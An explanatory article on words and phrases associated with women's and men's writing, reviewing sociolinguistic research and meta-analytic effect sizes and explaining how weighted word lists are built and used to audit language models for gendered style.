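# Gender-Associated Words and Their Use in Auditing Text Models

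## How language can point to gender, and what a word-list audit does

On average, women use some words and phrases more often in their writing than men do, and men use others more often. Researchers in linguistics and computer science have used these differences to make lists that assign each word a number. They use the lists to check text models, which are programs that classify, score or generate text, such as the large language models behind chatbots. They may check whether a model writes in a style associated with one gender, or whether it responds differently to people who write in different styles. Most of the research is on English.

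In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took a real chatbot user's request for a cover letter for a British tourist visa application and had the language model GPT-4 reword it in two ways. One version begins "Could you possibly help us out by drafting a cover letter", adds "if it's not too much trouble", and then asks whether "we" could see another version. The other begins "Write a cover letter for a UK Tourist Visa" and then uses a three-word command to request a second version. Both versions request the same task, but the first contains a hedge (an expression that softens a statement, here "possibly") and uses "us" and "we". Sociolinguists have linked both habits to women.

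A model that receives the first wording might infer that a woman wrote it. It might also infer that the writer is polite, unsure what to ask for, writing on behalf of a family, or hoping for a chatty reply, and any of these inferences could change its answer even if gender played no part. Someone who sees only that the two answers differ cannot tell which inference caused the difference, or whether any did.

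### Grammar, meaning and frequency

In many languages, grammar shows the speaker's gender. In Slovak, "I am emotional" is "Som emotívny" for a man and "Som emotívna" for a woman. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023), which builds a set of test sentences around this feature of Slavic languages, gives similar examples from the Russian past tense and Croatian modal verbs. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, extended the sentences to 30 European languages and found that some mark gender less consistently. In Italian, "I gave up" is "mi sono arreso" for a man and "mi sono arresa" for a woman, but "I founded" is "ho fondato" for both. By their count, 20 of the 30 languages express gender on adjectives, nouns or verbs. English is one of the other ten, and its first-person sentences have no endings that differ between women and men.

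Some languages go further than Slovak and mark the gender of the speaker or listener in any type of sentence. *On Male and Female Speech and More* surveys 41 indigenous South American languages for such rules, which can affect vocabulary, pronunciation and the forms of words. Speakers may not follow these rules strictly, even when linguists describe them as absolute. In *Categorical Gender Myths in Native America*, Trechter studied conversations in Lakhota, which has small grammatical elements considered proper to one sex, and found that both women and men sometimes used the other sex's forms. *Exceptional Speakers* (2014) makes a related objection to the old division of languages into "sex-exclusive" and "sex-preferential", which made speakers of non-European languages look bound by rigid rules while English speakers looked free to choose.

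Some English words, such as "mother" and "king", have gender as part of their meaning, which linguists call lexical gender. In *Towards Lexical Gender Inference*, Bartl and Leavy (2022) detect it by looking words up in dictionaries, reasoning that a definition of "nun" will mention a woman and a definition of "monk" a man. They distinguish lexical gender from the gender of pronouns like "she", which identify a particular person as female or male, and from facts about society. Most nurses are women, and most texts that mention a nurse probably go on to say "she", but "nurse" has no lexical gender, and a program that guesses the gender of nouns from nearby pronouns could easily get it wrong. Lexical gender and third-person pronouns mainly give information about the people in a text rather than its writer, since anyone can write "She rang her brother."

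The remaining differences are in frequency, which is the subject here. Park, Yaden and colleagues (2016), in *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, define gender-linked features as those "used consistently more by one gender than the other", and include sentence length among them. Word lists need only a narrower term, "marker", which means a word, phrase or spelling that women and men use at different average rates. Nothing in the meaning of "maybe" has to do with women, so finding markers requires counting how often women and men use a word, not looking it up in a dictionary.

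A difference in averages is weak evidence about any one text, because everybody writes "maybe" sometimes. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2015) adds that more data about a person will not fully solve this problem, because people choose, to some extent, how they sound. A woman may play down her gender in certain settings by using words more typical of men, which makes it hard to predict how she will write on a given occasion. One Slovak adjective shows which gender the speaker is claiming, whereas an English marker only changes the odds of the author's gender, usually slightly.

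### The person speaking, the person spoken to and the person spoken about

A text can contain clues to its author's gender and to the gender of other people. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the gender of the person speaking, the person spoken to and the person spoken about. In the paper's example, "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", the names suggest a woman speaking to a man.

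They also asked annotators to rewrite sentences to make one of these genders clear, and the rewritten sentences contain very different kinds of evidence. "I went for a coffee with my friend and her dog" is plainly about a woman because of "her", and would give no evidence of gender without "and her dog". "I just got back from football practice" would lead many readers to guess that a man is speaking, because they associate football more often with men. That guess could be wrong, since women play and coach football too.

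Confusing the gender of the people a text mentions with the gender its style suggests for the author can ruin an audit. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot's stories read more like men's writing or women's, and counts words using a list with "husband", "dad" and "king" on the masculine side and "wife", "mum" and "queen" on the feminine side. The sentence "My husband is picking dad up from the station" gets two masculine points and no feminine ones. But *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, 2012) reports that on Twitter, "husband" and "dad" were markers of female authors, and "wife" was a marker of male authors. The auditor has therefore recorded a masculine style where the limited evidence about authorship points the other way. More text would not help, because the error pushes in the same direction every time. A chatbot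 that wrote hundreds of family stories in the voice of a married woman could still score as strongly masculine.

It is just as easy to mistake words used about women for words women use. Dinan and colleagues list words that are unusually common in Wikipedia biographies of women, including "pregnant" and "romantically". The list reflects how Wikipedia's editors write about women, and there is no particular reason to expect women to favour these words in their own prose. Other audits concern the gender of the recipient. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) has language models write messages aimed at men or at women and compares how often words from categories such as "agentic" (roughly, assertive) and "communal" appear. Its counts could show that a model addresses men and women differently, but they don't directly measure whether the model itself writes like a man or a woman.

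Dinan and colleagues criticize word lists for failing to distinguish the gender of the speaker, the person addressed and the person discussed. The lists they considered also contained only openly gendered words such as "sister" and "brother", and so left out words associated with gender only by how often they are used. They instead trained classifiers on whole sentences. A list built by comparing texts by women with texts by men avoids much of this criticism, since it can include words such as "maybe" and its scores refer to the author's gender. Their criticism that word lists ignore context still applies, because a list that scores single words must give "bag" the same score in "old bag", an insult to a woman, as in its usual sense of luggage.

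### From labelled texts to a claim about a model

A weighted word list, also called a lexicon, gives each word a number for how strongly, and in which direction, it is associated with gender. Sap, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media*, made one and released it to the public. They began with Facebook users who had agreed to share their status updates and had stated their gender. An algorithm then worked out which weights best separated the women's word frequencies from the men's (there are several ways to do this, and they give different lists). To apply the list to a new text, one adds up the weighted frequencies:

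score = sum over all listed words of: weight of the word × (number of times it occurs ÷ total number of words in the text)

The gender model behind the list also adds a constant. By Sap and colleagues' convention, a resulting total of zero or above counts as female, and one below zero counts as male.

In an invented example, "husband" has a weight of 4, "maybe" a weight of 1 and "government" a weight of −3, while every other word and the constant are zero. A text of 100 words uses "husband" once, "maybe" twice and "government" three times. Its score is 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.09, or −0.03, which falls on the male side. If the author replaces one "government" with a word of zero weight, the score rises to exactly zero and the text counts as female, even though the author is the same person. The example also shows that topic can outweigh a stylistic habit such as hedging, since three uses of "government"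 more than offset "husband" and both uses of "maybe".

An audit is a systematic test of whether a model's behaviour differs between groups or styles. The auditor is interested in gender but uses the word list to measure word use as a proxy. Several steps connect the two. People with gender labels supply texts, which are used to calculate weights for the words on the list. The weights are then used to score new texts, and the auditor uses the scores to make a claim about a model.

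Each step adds assumptions that later steps cannot remove. Sap and colleagues used the gender that users stated, whereas Bamman and colleagues assigned gender from first names using United States government records, so they would count a man as a woman if his name was more common among women. The weights then describe particular people in a particular place and period, which for Sap and colleagues' main dataset means English-speaking Facebook users between 2009 and 2011. If "government" has a negative weight in such a list, that is because of who posted about politics on Facebook in those years, and the weight could well be different for office email or for Facebook today.

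Going from a score to a claim about the writer is perhaps the largest inference in the audit. When a person wrote the text, a researcher can compare the score with that person's gender and see how often the list is right. Text generated by a language model has no author gender, so this check is impossible. "The model writes like a man" can then only mean that its word frequencies are closer to those of the men who supplied the labelled texts than to those of the women. That is narrower than it sounds, though it may be well worth knowing.

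Auditors use the method in two main ways. One is to score what a model writes. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), for instance, has language models rewrite people's texts and checks whether classifiers that guess the author's gender change their guesses. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) gives each artificial user of a social network a weekly score from 0 for definitively male style to 100 for definitively female. The score comes from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of a word list. Its meaning is uncertain in the same way as a word-list score's, and it is also harder to check. Readers can look up the weights in a lexicon to see which words produced a score, but they can't do that with GPT-4o-mini.

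The other use is to vary the model's input and see how its responses change. The two visa requests are matched rewrites, which are versions of one text that have the same content but use different markers, women-associated in one and men-associated in the other. Van Koevering and Field chose the markers from earlier sociolinguistic research, much of which follows the work of the linguist Robin Lakoff. Besides hedges and "we", the markers include adjectives such as "lovely" and tag questions, which are short questions added to a statement ("isn't it?"). The auditor sends both versions to the model and compares the answers.

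This comparison doesn't use anyone's gender. Van Koevering and Field note that the features are not exclusive to either gender and that their results hold for anyone who writes this way. A difference between the answers therefore primarily shows how the model treats people who hedge, and how much it also shows about the treatment of women depends on how much more women hedge. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 6 in 100 requests from women and 4 in 100 from men contain a hedge, and that a model always gives hedged requests a worse answer. In the matched rewrites, the hedged version would get a worse answer every time, but among actual users, 6% of women's requests and 4% of men's would get one.

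## The words and phrases that research associates with women and men

Much of the research on whether women hedge more than men goes back to *Language and Woman's Place* (Lakoff, 1973), which described a way of speaking American English that Lakoff called "women's language" and argued that it gave other people a reason not to take women seriously. Linguists and psychologists have been testing her claims ever since. Some have held up in a modest form, and others have hardly been tested properly. The clearest differences between women's and men's writing mostly involve words she did not discuss, such as "I" and "the".

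### Lakoff's list and her explanation

Some of Lakoff's examples concern vocabulary. She wrote that a woman could call a wall "mauve" without anyone noticing, but the word would stand out from a man. In her account, women said "oh dear" where men said "shit". Both could call an idea "great" or "terrific", but "adorable", "charming", "lovely" and "divine" were used largely by women.

Robin Lakoff's 1973 paper "Language and Woman's Place" also associates some grammatical patterns with women. Lakoff thought women were more likely to add a tag question to their own opinions ("The war in Vietnam is terrible, isn't it?") and to use several softeners in a request ("Won't you please close the door?"). She also described a rising tone on plain answers, which is rarely visible in writing. She mentioned the emphatic "so" of "I feel so unhappy!" only in a footnote, where she called the facts controversial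 and noted that male academics used it too. She added hedges such as "sort of" in her 1975 book of the same title.

Lakoff explained these speech patterns by social power. Adults scold a girl who "talks rough", so she learns to avoid forceful statements, and as a woman she finds that people take her way of speaking as a sign that she cannot think clearly. If power is the cause, other people outside business and politics should talk this way too, and Lakoff believed they did. She wrote that "lovely" was also acceptable from male academics, ministers and upper-class British men. Few people would call the British upper class powerless, but Lakoff argued that a gentleman of leisure, like a middle-class American housewife, did not have to show any commitment to work.

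Lakoff acknowledged that she had mainly examined her own speech and that of her acquaintances, along with television commercials and comedies. She said she had an impression of how tag questions were used, but no precise statistics. She defended her approach by noting that a researcher might record hours of conversation before anyone produced a relevant sentence. She offered the article as "a goad to further research".

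Relying on intuition is risky here because it is hard to separate how women talk from how people expect them to talk. Lakoff suggested showing people two sentences about peanut butter in the refrigerator, one starting "Oh dear" and the other "Shit", and asking which a woman had said. People would very probably agree, but they could agree even if women and men swore equally often. Hall's *Language and Marginalized Places* (2004) points out that Lakoff repeatedly called women's language a stereotype, and that later researchers studied it as a set of ideas about femininity that speakers can draw on.

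### Early tests

Dubois and Crouch published one of the first counts of tag questions in 1975. They recorded the discussions at a small academic conference and noted 33, all from men. One conference is weak evidence about men in general, and the men may have had more chances to speak, but the result showed that Lakoff's rule did not hold everywhere. Deborah Cameron and colleagues later counted more tag questions from men than from women in recordings of British conversation.

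Tag questions also serve different purposes, which a simple count doesn't distinguish. "It's a nice day, isn't it?" invites someone to chat, "The train leaves at six, doesn't it?" asks for confirmation, and "You didn't even read it, did you?" is an attack. Lakoff knew that tags had several uses, and her claim was about speakers who use them to avoid committing to an opinion. In work published in 1984, Janet Holmes therefore sorted the tags in a collection of recorded speech by function. The women used more tags than the men, 51 to 39, but mostly not for the reason Lakoff gave. About 59% of the women's tags drew another person into the conversation, compared with about 25% of the men's. Tags that expressed real uncertainty made up 35% of the women's and 61% of the men's.

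O'Barr and Atkins studied the role of power by analysing how witnesses spoke in recordings of North Carolina trials. They looked for hedges, intensifiers, polite forms and other features from Lakoff's list. Some women used very few of them, particularly those who testified as experts, and some men used many. Witnesses who used many of the features tended to have low social standing and little experience of courtrooms, so O'Barr and Atkins proposed the name "powerless language". This supports Lakoff's explanation better than her label. If women hedge more because they more often hold junior positions, hedging is partly a sign of rank.

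In *Lakoff and Women's Language*, Svendsen (2019) reviewed four tests of Lakoff's claims and argued that tentative speech depends on the listener's gender and the make-up of the group, as well as on the speaker.

### How large is a difference of 0.2?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which helps when single studies are small and disagree. *Sex Differences in Powerful/Powerless Language Use* (Grob and Allen, 1996) combined 30 studies with 3,012 participants and concluded that men used more powerful language. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) provides the most useful figures for Lakoff's features. It covered 29 studies of face-to-face conversation, with 3,502 participants, and estimated an average difference of 0.23.

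That number is a standardised difference, usually written *d*:

d = (women's average − men's average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. Suppose men use 10 hedges per 1,000 words on average, women use 11, and the standard deviation in both groups is 5. Then *d* is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, which is conventionally the lowest value that counts as a "small" effect.

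If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, *d* also determines how far the curves overlap and how often a randomly chosen woman will score higher than a randomly chosen man:

overlap = 2Φ(−d ÷ 2)

chance that the woman scores higher = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a *d* of 0.2, the overlap is about 92% and the chance is about 56%, where 50% would mean no difference. With equal numbers of women and men, guessing "woman" whenever a person hedged more than 10.5 times per 1,000 words would be right about 54% of the time.

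Leaper and Robnett put the overlap at 85% for the same *d* because they used an older measure, which divides the area the two curves share by the total area they cover.

Real word counts don't follow a bell curve. Most emails contain no tag questions, for example, so a randomly chosen email from a woman and one from a man will most likely both have none. The percentages are best read as a guide to the size of a small effect.

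### Which features differ, and where

Leaper and Robnett also estimated the difference for each kind of tentative speech. It was largest for intensifiers such as "so" and "really" (0.38), followed by expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure if this is right" (0.33) and tag questions (0.23). It was smallest for hedges such as "I guess" and "kind of" (0.15), which are probably the best-known kind. Each estimate is based on only 9 to 14 tests, so the gaps between them could be due to chance. Counting intensifiers as tentative speech is also debatable. Lakoff thought that "so" was a way to avoid a stronger commitment, but "That report was so hard" hardly sounds tentative.

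The overall estimate depends somewhat on which results are included. It fell from 0.23 to 0.15 when Leaper and Robnett removed the most extreme 10% of results, and to 0.12 when they removed 20%. It rose to 0.27 when they left out six samples that they had entered as zero because the original researchers reported only that the difference was not significant.

Setting mattered more. The average difference was 0.28 in laboratories and 0.09 elsewhere, where the margin of error included zero. Undergraduates showed a difference of 0.31 and other adults 0.10. Since every undergraduate study took place in a laboratory, nobody can tell from these data whether youth or the unfamiliar setting mattered more. Differences were larger in conversations longer than ten minutes than in shorter ones. They also seemed larger in groups than in pairs, though the evidence for this was weaker. The year of publication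 had no clear effect.

Leaper and Robnett used the same data to test whether power explains the difference. If women speak tentatively because men dominate them, the difference should grow when women and men talk to each other. Instead, it was smaller in mixed-gender conversations (0.21) than in same-gender ones (0.37). Leaper and Robnett suggest that tentative speech often shows consideration for the listener, which fits Holmes's results. But only five samples, totaling 209 people, compared women talking to women with men talking to men, so the test is too weak to rule out power.

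Leaper and Ayres (2007), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Variations in Adults' Language Use*, had earlier covered three broader kinds of behaviour:

- Affiliative speech, such as agreement and praise: women used slightly more (0.12, from 47 studies).
- Assertive speech, such as suggestions and disagreement: men used slightly more (0.09, from 39 studies).
- Amount of talk: men talked slightly more (0.14, from 63 studies).

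All three are below the usual threshold for a small effect. They also combine differences in both directions. Men made more suggestions (0.27), women criticised slightly more (0.13), and across 11 tests women and men gave orders or other direct instructions equally often. This last result matters for matched rewrites like the two visa requests, where the version meant to sound like a man consists of bare commands. The differences in affiliative and assertive speech appeared mainly when people talked to others of their own gender, and almost disappeared in mixed company (0.01 and 0.03). They were also smaller in studies published from 1986 onwards than in earlier ones.

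Whether women or men talk more depends heavily on the situation. Leaper and Ayres found that men talked much more in discussions of impersonal topics (0.79), while women talked more in activities with children (0.43, from only two studies). Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), in *Are Women Really (Not) More Talkative Than Men?*, studied daily life using portable recorders worn by 2,197 people. Women spoke an estimated 13,349 words a day and men 11,950. Individuals varied enormously, and the only clear difference between women and men was in early and middle adulthood, when women spoke about 3,000 more words a day.

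These studies of speech may not apply to typed messages. One experiment on writing suggests that the result can depend on the topic. According to UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?*, the communication researcher Nicholas Palomares found no gender difference in tentativeness when people wrote emails about neutral subjects, such as recommending a restaurant. He concluded that both women and men become more tentative when a topic makes them think about gender and seems to belong to the other gender. If so, a man asking a chatbot about make-up might hedge more than a woman would, and an average over all topics would not show this.

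### Pronouns, articles and other common words

Researchers can count every word in a large collection of text, called a corpus, instead of starting from a list of suspected differences. This often turns up words too ordinary for anyone to notice.

*Gender, Genre, and Writing Style in Formal Written Texts* (Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, 2003) compared 604 documents from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. The documents totaled about 25 million words, with equal numbers by women and men in each genre. Women used many more pronouns, and men used many more words that specify a noun, such as "the", "that" and numbers. Yet the two groups referred to people and things about equally often. For example, a woman might be more likely to write "she told them" where a man would write "the doctor told the two patients".

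Argamon and colleagues connected the differences between women's and men's writing to a distinction that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to compare kinds of text. Involved style has many pronouns and present-tense verbs and resembles conversation. Informational style has more prepositions, long words and adjectives placed before nouns, as in "a new tax law". They found that women's writing was more involved and men's more informational, even in formal texts. Women's writing also shared features with fiction, and men's with non-fiction, so genre is a serious confounder in any comparison that doesn't balance it.

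*Gender Differences in Language Use* (Newman and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 14,000 texts from 70 studies, including essays, exams, fiction and transcribed conversation. It used LIWC, a program that counts words in fixed categories such as pronouns or family. Pronouns made up about 14.2% of women's words and 12.7% of men's, a standardised difference of 0.36. Women also used more words about social life (0.21). Men used more articles and more long words (0.24 each) and swore more (0.22). These differences are also small, but they come from far more people than the studies of tag questions. The differences were larger in tasks where people could write as they liked.

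Speech shows some of the same patterns. Rayson, Leech and Hodges (1997) compared women's and men's words in the conversational part of the British National Corpus. The words most typical of women included "she", "her", "I" and Lakoff's "lovely", while those most typical of men included "the", several numbers and several swear words.

In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) tested each common word and phrase in 15.4 million Facebook messages from 75,000 volunteers separately for a link with gender, age and personality. This method can find associations that fixed word categories miss because no one thought to include them. Emotion words ("excited"), affectionate phrases ("love you") and heart symbols were more typical of women, while swear words and "xbox" were more typical of men. Phrases also showed patterns that single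 words would hide. Men put "my" before "wife" or "girlfriend" more often than women put it before "husband" or "boyfriend", even though women use pronouns such as "I" and "my" more overall.

An open search of this kind finds topics, such as the Xbox console, as readily as habits of style. Schwartz and colleagues warn against applying such results outside their original setting. They note that several studies found more emoticons in women's writing, but a study of 100 teenage bloggers found that boys used more.

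### Scientific writing

Scientific abstracts are a harder test, because they leave less room for personal style. In *Investigating individual writing style as a contributor to gender gaps in science* (2022, since expanded), Kedrick and colleagues compared 512,940 single-author papers, matching each paper by a woman with one by a man from the same field and year. They measured involved style by counting pronouns, questions and the word "and". Women used 4.78 of these per 100 words and men used 4.55.

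The standard deviation was about 2.1, so *d* is roughly 0.11. A randomly chosen abstract by a woman would be more involved than a randomly chosen one by a man about 53% of the time. The author's gender explained 0.3% of the variation between abstracts, and adding the field and year raised this to 17%.

Almost all of the difference came from the word "and", which women used 3.16 times per 100 words and men 2.94 times. Pronouns, which differed most clearly in earlier corpora, were nearly equal at 1.60 and 1.58. Kedrick and colleagues illustrate the two styles with a finance abstract by a woman that opens with a series of questions and one by a man that is full of dollar amounts. The pair is rather misleading, because questions were equally rare in both groups across the whole sample. An auditor who took "involved style" from this paper and wrote prompts full of "I" and "you" would be using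 features that barely differed between women and men.

The overall gap was several times larger in the social sciences than in the physical sciences, which agrees with Newman and colleagues' finding that freer tasks show larger differences. The gap also appeared in the full text of papers, in every section from introduction to discussion. The earlier *Ungendered writing* (Horbach, Schneider and Sainte-Marie, 2022) found only minimal differences in funding applications, but it covered the natural and technical sciences, where Kedrick and colleagues would also expect very little difference.

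Someone other than the named author can affect the style of a patent. Patents by women had a ratio of involved to informational features 2.3% higher than patents by men. The ratio was 5.1% higher when the patent lawyer was a woman, so the lawyer's gender predicted the style of the abstract better than the inventor's did.

Male and female scientists also differ slightly in how often they praise their own work. Lerchenmueller and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of more than 100,000 papers for 25 words such as "unprecedented" and "unique", as Winter reports in *Men Promote Scientific Findings More Effusively than Women Do*. At least one of the words appeared in 10.9% of papers whose first and last authors were both women, and in 12.2% of the rest.

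### Well-supported features and weaker ones

The best evidence is for common words that Lakoff left out, with women using more pronouns and men using more articles and numbers. Her claim about swearing is also well supported. Studies of conversation give reasonable evidence of differences in intensifiers, expressions of uncertainty and tag questions, though much of it comes from students in laboratories. The difference in hedges is even smaller.

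Lakoff's claims about women's adjectives and colour words have been tested less than their fame suggests. In the British conversations, women did use "lovely" more than men. But Taylor, in *Hedging but no "Feminine" Adjectives*, found no sign that women used such adjectives more in business-themed TED talks, although they did use more tag questions. Speakers rehearse those talks, and Taylor notes that a larger corpus and a more modern list might give a different answer. For colours, experiments since the 1970s have found that women give more specific names when shown samples, but these experiments don't measure how often people use words like "mauve" in everyday writing such as email.

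In the table, a positive effect size means that women use the feature more. "Strong" means that large samples from more than one kind of text or speech show a difference in the same direction, even if the difference is small.

| Feature | Examples | Used more by | Effect size (*d*) | Setting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "I", "she" | Women | Newman and colleagues: 0.36; Kedrick and colleagues: 0.01 | Mixed texts; scientific abstracts | Strong, except in abstracts |
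| Articles and other determiners | "the", "that" | Men | Newman and colleagues: −0.24 (articles); Kedrick and colleagues: −0.07 | Mixed texts; scientific abstracts | Strong |
| Swear words | "shit" | Men | Newman and colleagues: −0.22 | Mixed texts, conversation, Facebook | Strong |
| Social and emotional words | "love you", "excited" | Women | Newman and colleagues: 0.21 (social words) | Mixed texts, Facebook | Strong |
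| Intensifiers | "so", "really" | Women | Leaper and Robnett: 0.38 | Conversation | Moderate |
| Expressions of uncertainty | "I'm not sure if this is right" | Women | Leaper and Robnett: 0.33 | Conversation | Moderate |
| Tag questions | "isn't it?" | Women on average | Leaper and Robnett: 0.23 | Conversation | Moderate, with some opposite results |
| "And" | "and" | Women | Kedrick and colleagues: 0.15 | Scientific abstracts | Moderate |
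| Words that promote one's findings | "unprecedented" | Men | No *d*; 12.2% of papers against 10.9% | Scientific titles and abstracts | Moderate, from one large study |
| Hedges | "I guess", "kind of" | Women | Leaper and Robnett: 0.15 | Conversation | Weak to moderate |
| Orders and direct instructions | "Close the door" | Neither | Leaper and Ayres: 0.00 | Conversation | No difference found |
| "Lovely" | "a lovely idea" | Women in conversation | No *d* | British conversation; TED talks | Mixed |
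| Specific colour words | "mauve", "ecru" | Women | No *d* for ordinary text | Colour-naming experiments | Weak for ordinary writing |
| Other approving adjectives | "adorable", "divine" | Women, according to Lakoff | No *d* | Lakoff's own observation | Mainly repeated by citation |
| Heavily softened requests | "Won't you please ..." | Women, according to Lakoff | No *d* | Lakoff's own observation | Mainly repeated by citation |

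## How the words get their weights

Women use more pronouns than men on average, and men use more articles, but someone still has to decide how many points "we" should get in an audit and how many uses of "the" should cancel it out. Researchers have given every word the same weight, asked people to rate words, compared how often women and men use each word, trained classifiers, and estimated which words change a neural network's output. These methods measure different things, so they can give the same word very different weights, sometimes with opposite signs.

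### Hand-made lists with equal weights

The simplest method is to pick words that people already regard as masculine or feminine and give them all equal weight. Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011), in *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, made such a list to study whether the wording of job advertisements puts women off. They drew on published lists of "agentic" and "communal" terms and on personality traits that earlier psychologists had classed as masculine or feminine. Their list has 42 masculine entries, such as "ambitio\*", "compet\*" and "lead\*", and 40 feminine ones, such as "loyal\*", "support\*" and "understand\*". The asterisk stands for any ending.

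A program then calculates the percentage of each advertisement's words that match the masculine entries and the percentage that match the feminine ones. Every match counts equally, so "leader" raises the masculine score as much as "reckless" does. A 200-word advertisement with three masculine words and one feminine word scores 1.5% masculine and 0.5% feminine.

In 493 advertisements from two Canadian job sites, masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated occupations and 0.70% for female-dominated ones, a difference of less than one word in a 300-word advertisement. Feminine words showed no clear difference. A second sample of 3,640 advertisements for student jobs gave a similar result, with 1.12% masculine words for male-dominated subjects and 0.91% for female-dominated ones.

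Entries that match any word ending cause some obvious errors. "Lead\*" counts a plumber's lead pipes as masculine, "commit\*" counts "committee" as feminine, and "respon\*" matches "Responsibilities", a standard heading in job advertisements. "Child\*" is more problematic because early childhood educator was one of the female-dominated occupations in the first sample, and the job title itself adds to an advertisement's feminine score.

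A larger limitation is that this list records stereotypes about what women and men are like, not counts of the words they write, so it is better suited to predicting how readers react. In one of Gaucher and colleagues' experiments, 43 students read job advertisements and estimated the percentage of women in each job. They guessed 43% for advertisements with masculine wording and 49% for those with feminine wording. But masculine words made up 8.4% of the masculine versions, about eight times their share in real advertisements, so the effect of ordinary wording is probably smaller.

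An auditor could reasonably use the list to check whether a model's job advertisements sound aimed at men, but it would be a poor way to check whether the model writes like a man, because the list includes no evidence that men write "ambitious" more often than women do.

Hand-made categories remain common in audits. *Who Gets Which Message?* uses nine of them and compares messages aimed at men with messages aimed at women by an odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means the category is more typical of the messages to men. For words about ability, the ratio was 2.66 with Llama 3.3 but 0.33 with GPT-4o. If ability words were labelled masculine in advance, they would therefore count as evidence that GPT-4o wrote to women in a more masculine way than to men.

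### Asking people to rate words

Ratings replace the researcher's judgement with the average judgement of a panel. *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) is probably the largest set of gender ratings for English, with 5,553 words. An earlier set covered only 600. For the Glasgow set, 829 people at the University of Glasgow rated words on a seven-point scale of gender association and on eight other scales for qualities such as familiarity. Each word received about 33 ratings.

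*Machine individuality* (2026) collects ratings from language models on a scale from 1 ("very feminine") to 7 ("very masculine"), with 4 as neutral. An auditor could turn such ratings into weights by subtracting them from 4. A word with an average rating of 5.5 would get a weight of −1.5, and a word rated 3 would get +1. Unlike equal weights, these can separate slightly masculine words from very masculine ones.

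Scott and colleagues also collected separate ratings for different meanings of some words, such as "ball (dance)" and "ball (sphere)". These ratings help only if the auditor's program can identify which meaning a text uses.

On a single scale, a rating of 4 could mean that a word seems neither masculine nor feminine, or that it seems both. Jankowiak, Naranowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotypically thinking*, therefore had people rate 240 Polish and 240 English nouns for femininity and masculinity separately. They found that women were more sensitive to stereotypes in the nouns than men were, as were people whose own traits fitted conventional gender roles. The weights can therefore depend on who does the rating. In Glasgow, 72% of the raters were women, and the average age was about 22.

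For an audit of writing style, the main problem is that the ratings measure what a word means rather than who uses it. The prompt in *Machine individuality* defines a word's gender as "how strongly its meaning is associated with male or female behaviour". Most raters would surely place "husband" on the masculine side, yet on Twitter it was a marker of female authors. Adding more raters would make the word's weight more precise, but its sign would still be wrong.

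Ratings also tend to leave out the words with the best evidence of a gender association. Scott and colleagues covered nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so their norms don't include pronouns or articles. A panel would probably find a word like "the" hard to rate anyway.

A language model could supply the ratings at little expense, but using them to audit the same model would be circular, because the audit would compare the model's writing with the model's own stereotypes.

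### Comparing one word at a time

To find out which words women and men use, researchers can count every word in two collections of text, one by women and one by men. Turning a word's two counts into a sensible weight is harder than it looks. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) demonstrated this with speeches about abortion by Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate.

Subtracting one party's percentage for a word from the other's put "to" near the top of the Democratic list and "the" near the top of the Republican one. Very common words can differ noticeably by chance alone. Dividing one party's odds of using a word by the other's had the opposite fault of favouring obscure words. Republicans' odds of using "April" were 7.4 times those of Democrats, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants. If only one party used a word, the ratio was infinite.

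Many researchers delete common words. Monroe and colleagues objected that this would remove "her", which plainly matters in a debate about abortion. Deleting common words would do even more harm in a study of gender, because pronouns and articles show some of the most reliable differences between women's and men's writing.

The method adds imaginary text to both groups, in which every word occurs at its normal rate, then divides the resulting difference between the groups by its uncertainty. The imaginary counts, called a Dirichlet prior, can come from a larger background collection, as in *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016), which compared the words of female and male streamers.

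Let *y* be the number of times a word occurs in a group's texts and *n* the total number of words in them. Let *a* be the word's count in the imaginary text and *A* the length of that text. The log-odds difference is:

difference = ln[(*y*₁ + *a*) ÷ (*n*₁ + *A* − *y*₁ − *a*)] − ln[(*y*₂ + *a*) ÷ (*n*₂ + *A* − *y*₂ − *a*)]

Here group 1 is women and group 2 is men, so a positive result means that women use the word more. Its approximate variance, which measures uncertainty, and its *z*-score are:

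variance = 1 ÷ (*y*₁ + *a*) + 1 ÷ (*y*₂ + *a*)

*z* = difference ÷ √variance

Suppose a word occurs 60 times in 100,000 words by women and 20 times in 100,000 words by men. In the imaginary text it occurs 10 times in 25,000 words. The women's count becomes 70 out of 125,000, which leaves 124,930 other words, and the men's becomes 30, which leaves 124,970:

difference = ln(70 ÷ 124,930) − ln(30 ÷ 124,970) ≈ 0.85

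variance = 1 ÷ 70 + 1 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.048

*z* ≈ 0.85 ÷ 0.218 ≈ 3.9

A log-odds difference of 0.85 means that the women's odds are about 2.3 times the men's, compared with 3 times in the raw counts. The prior reduces the difference between the two groups, and reduces it more when there is less real text.

The effect is clearer with a rare word that women used three times and men never used. Its raw odds ratio is infinite. With an imaginary count of 0.5, the difference becomes about 1.9, more than twice that of the first word. But *z* is only about 1.3, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so a careful researcher would leave the word out.

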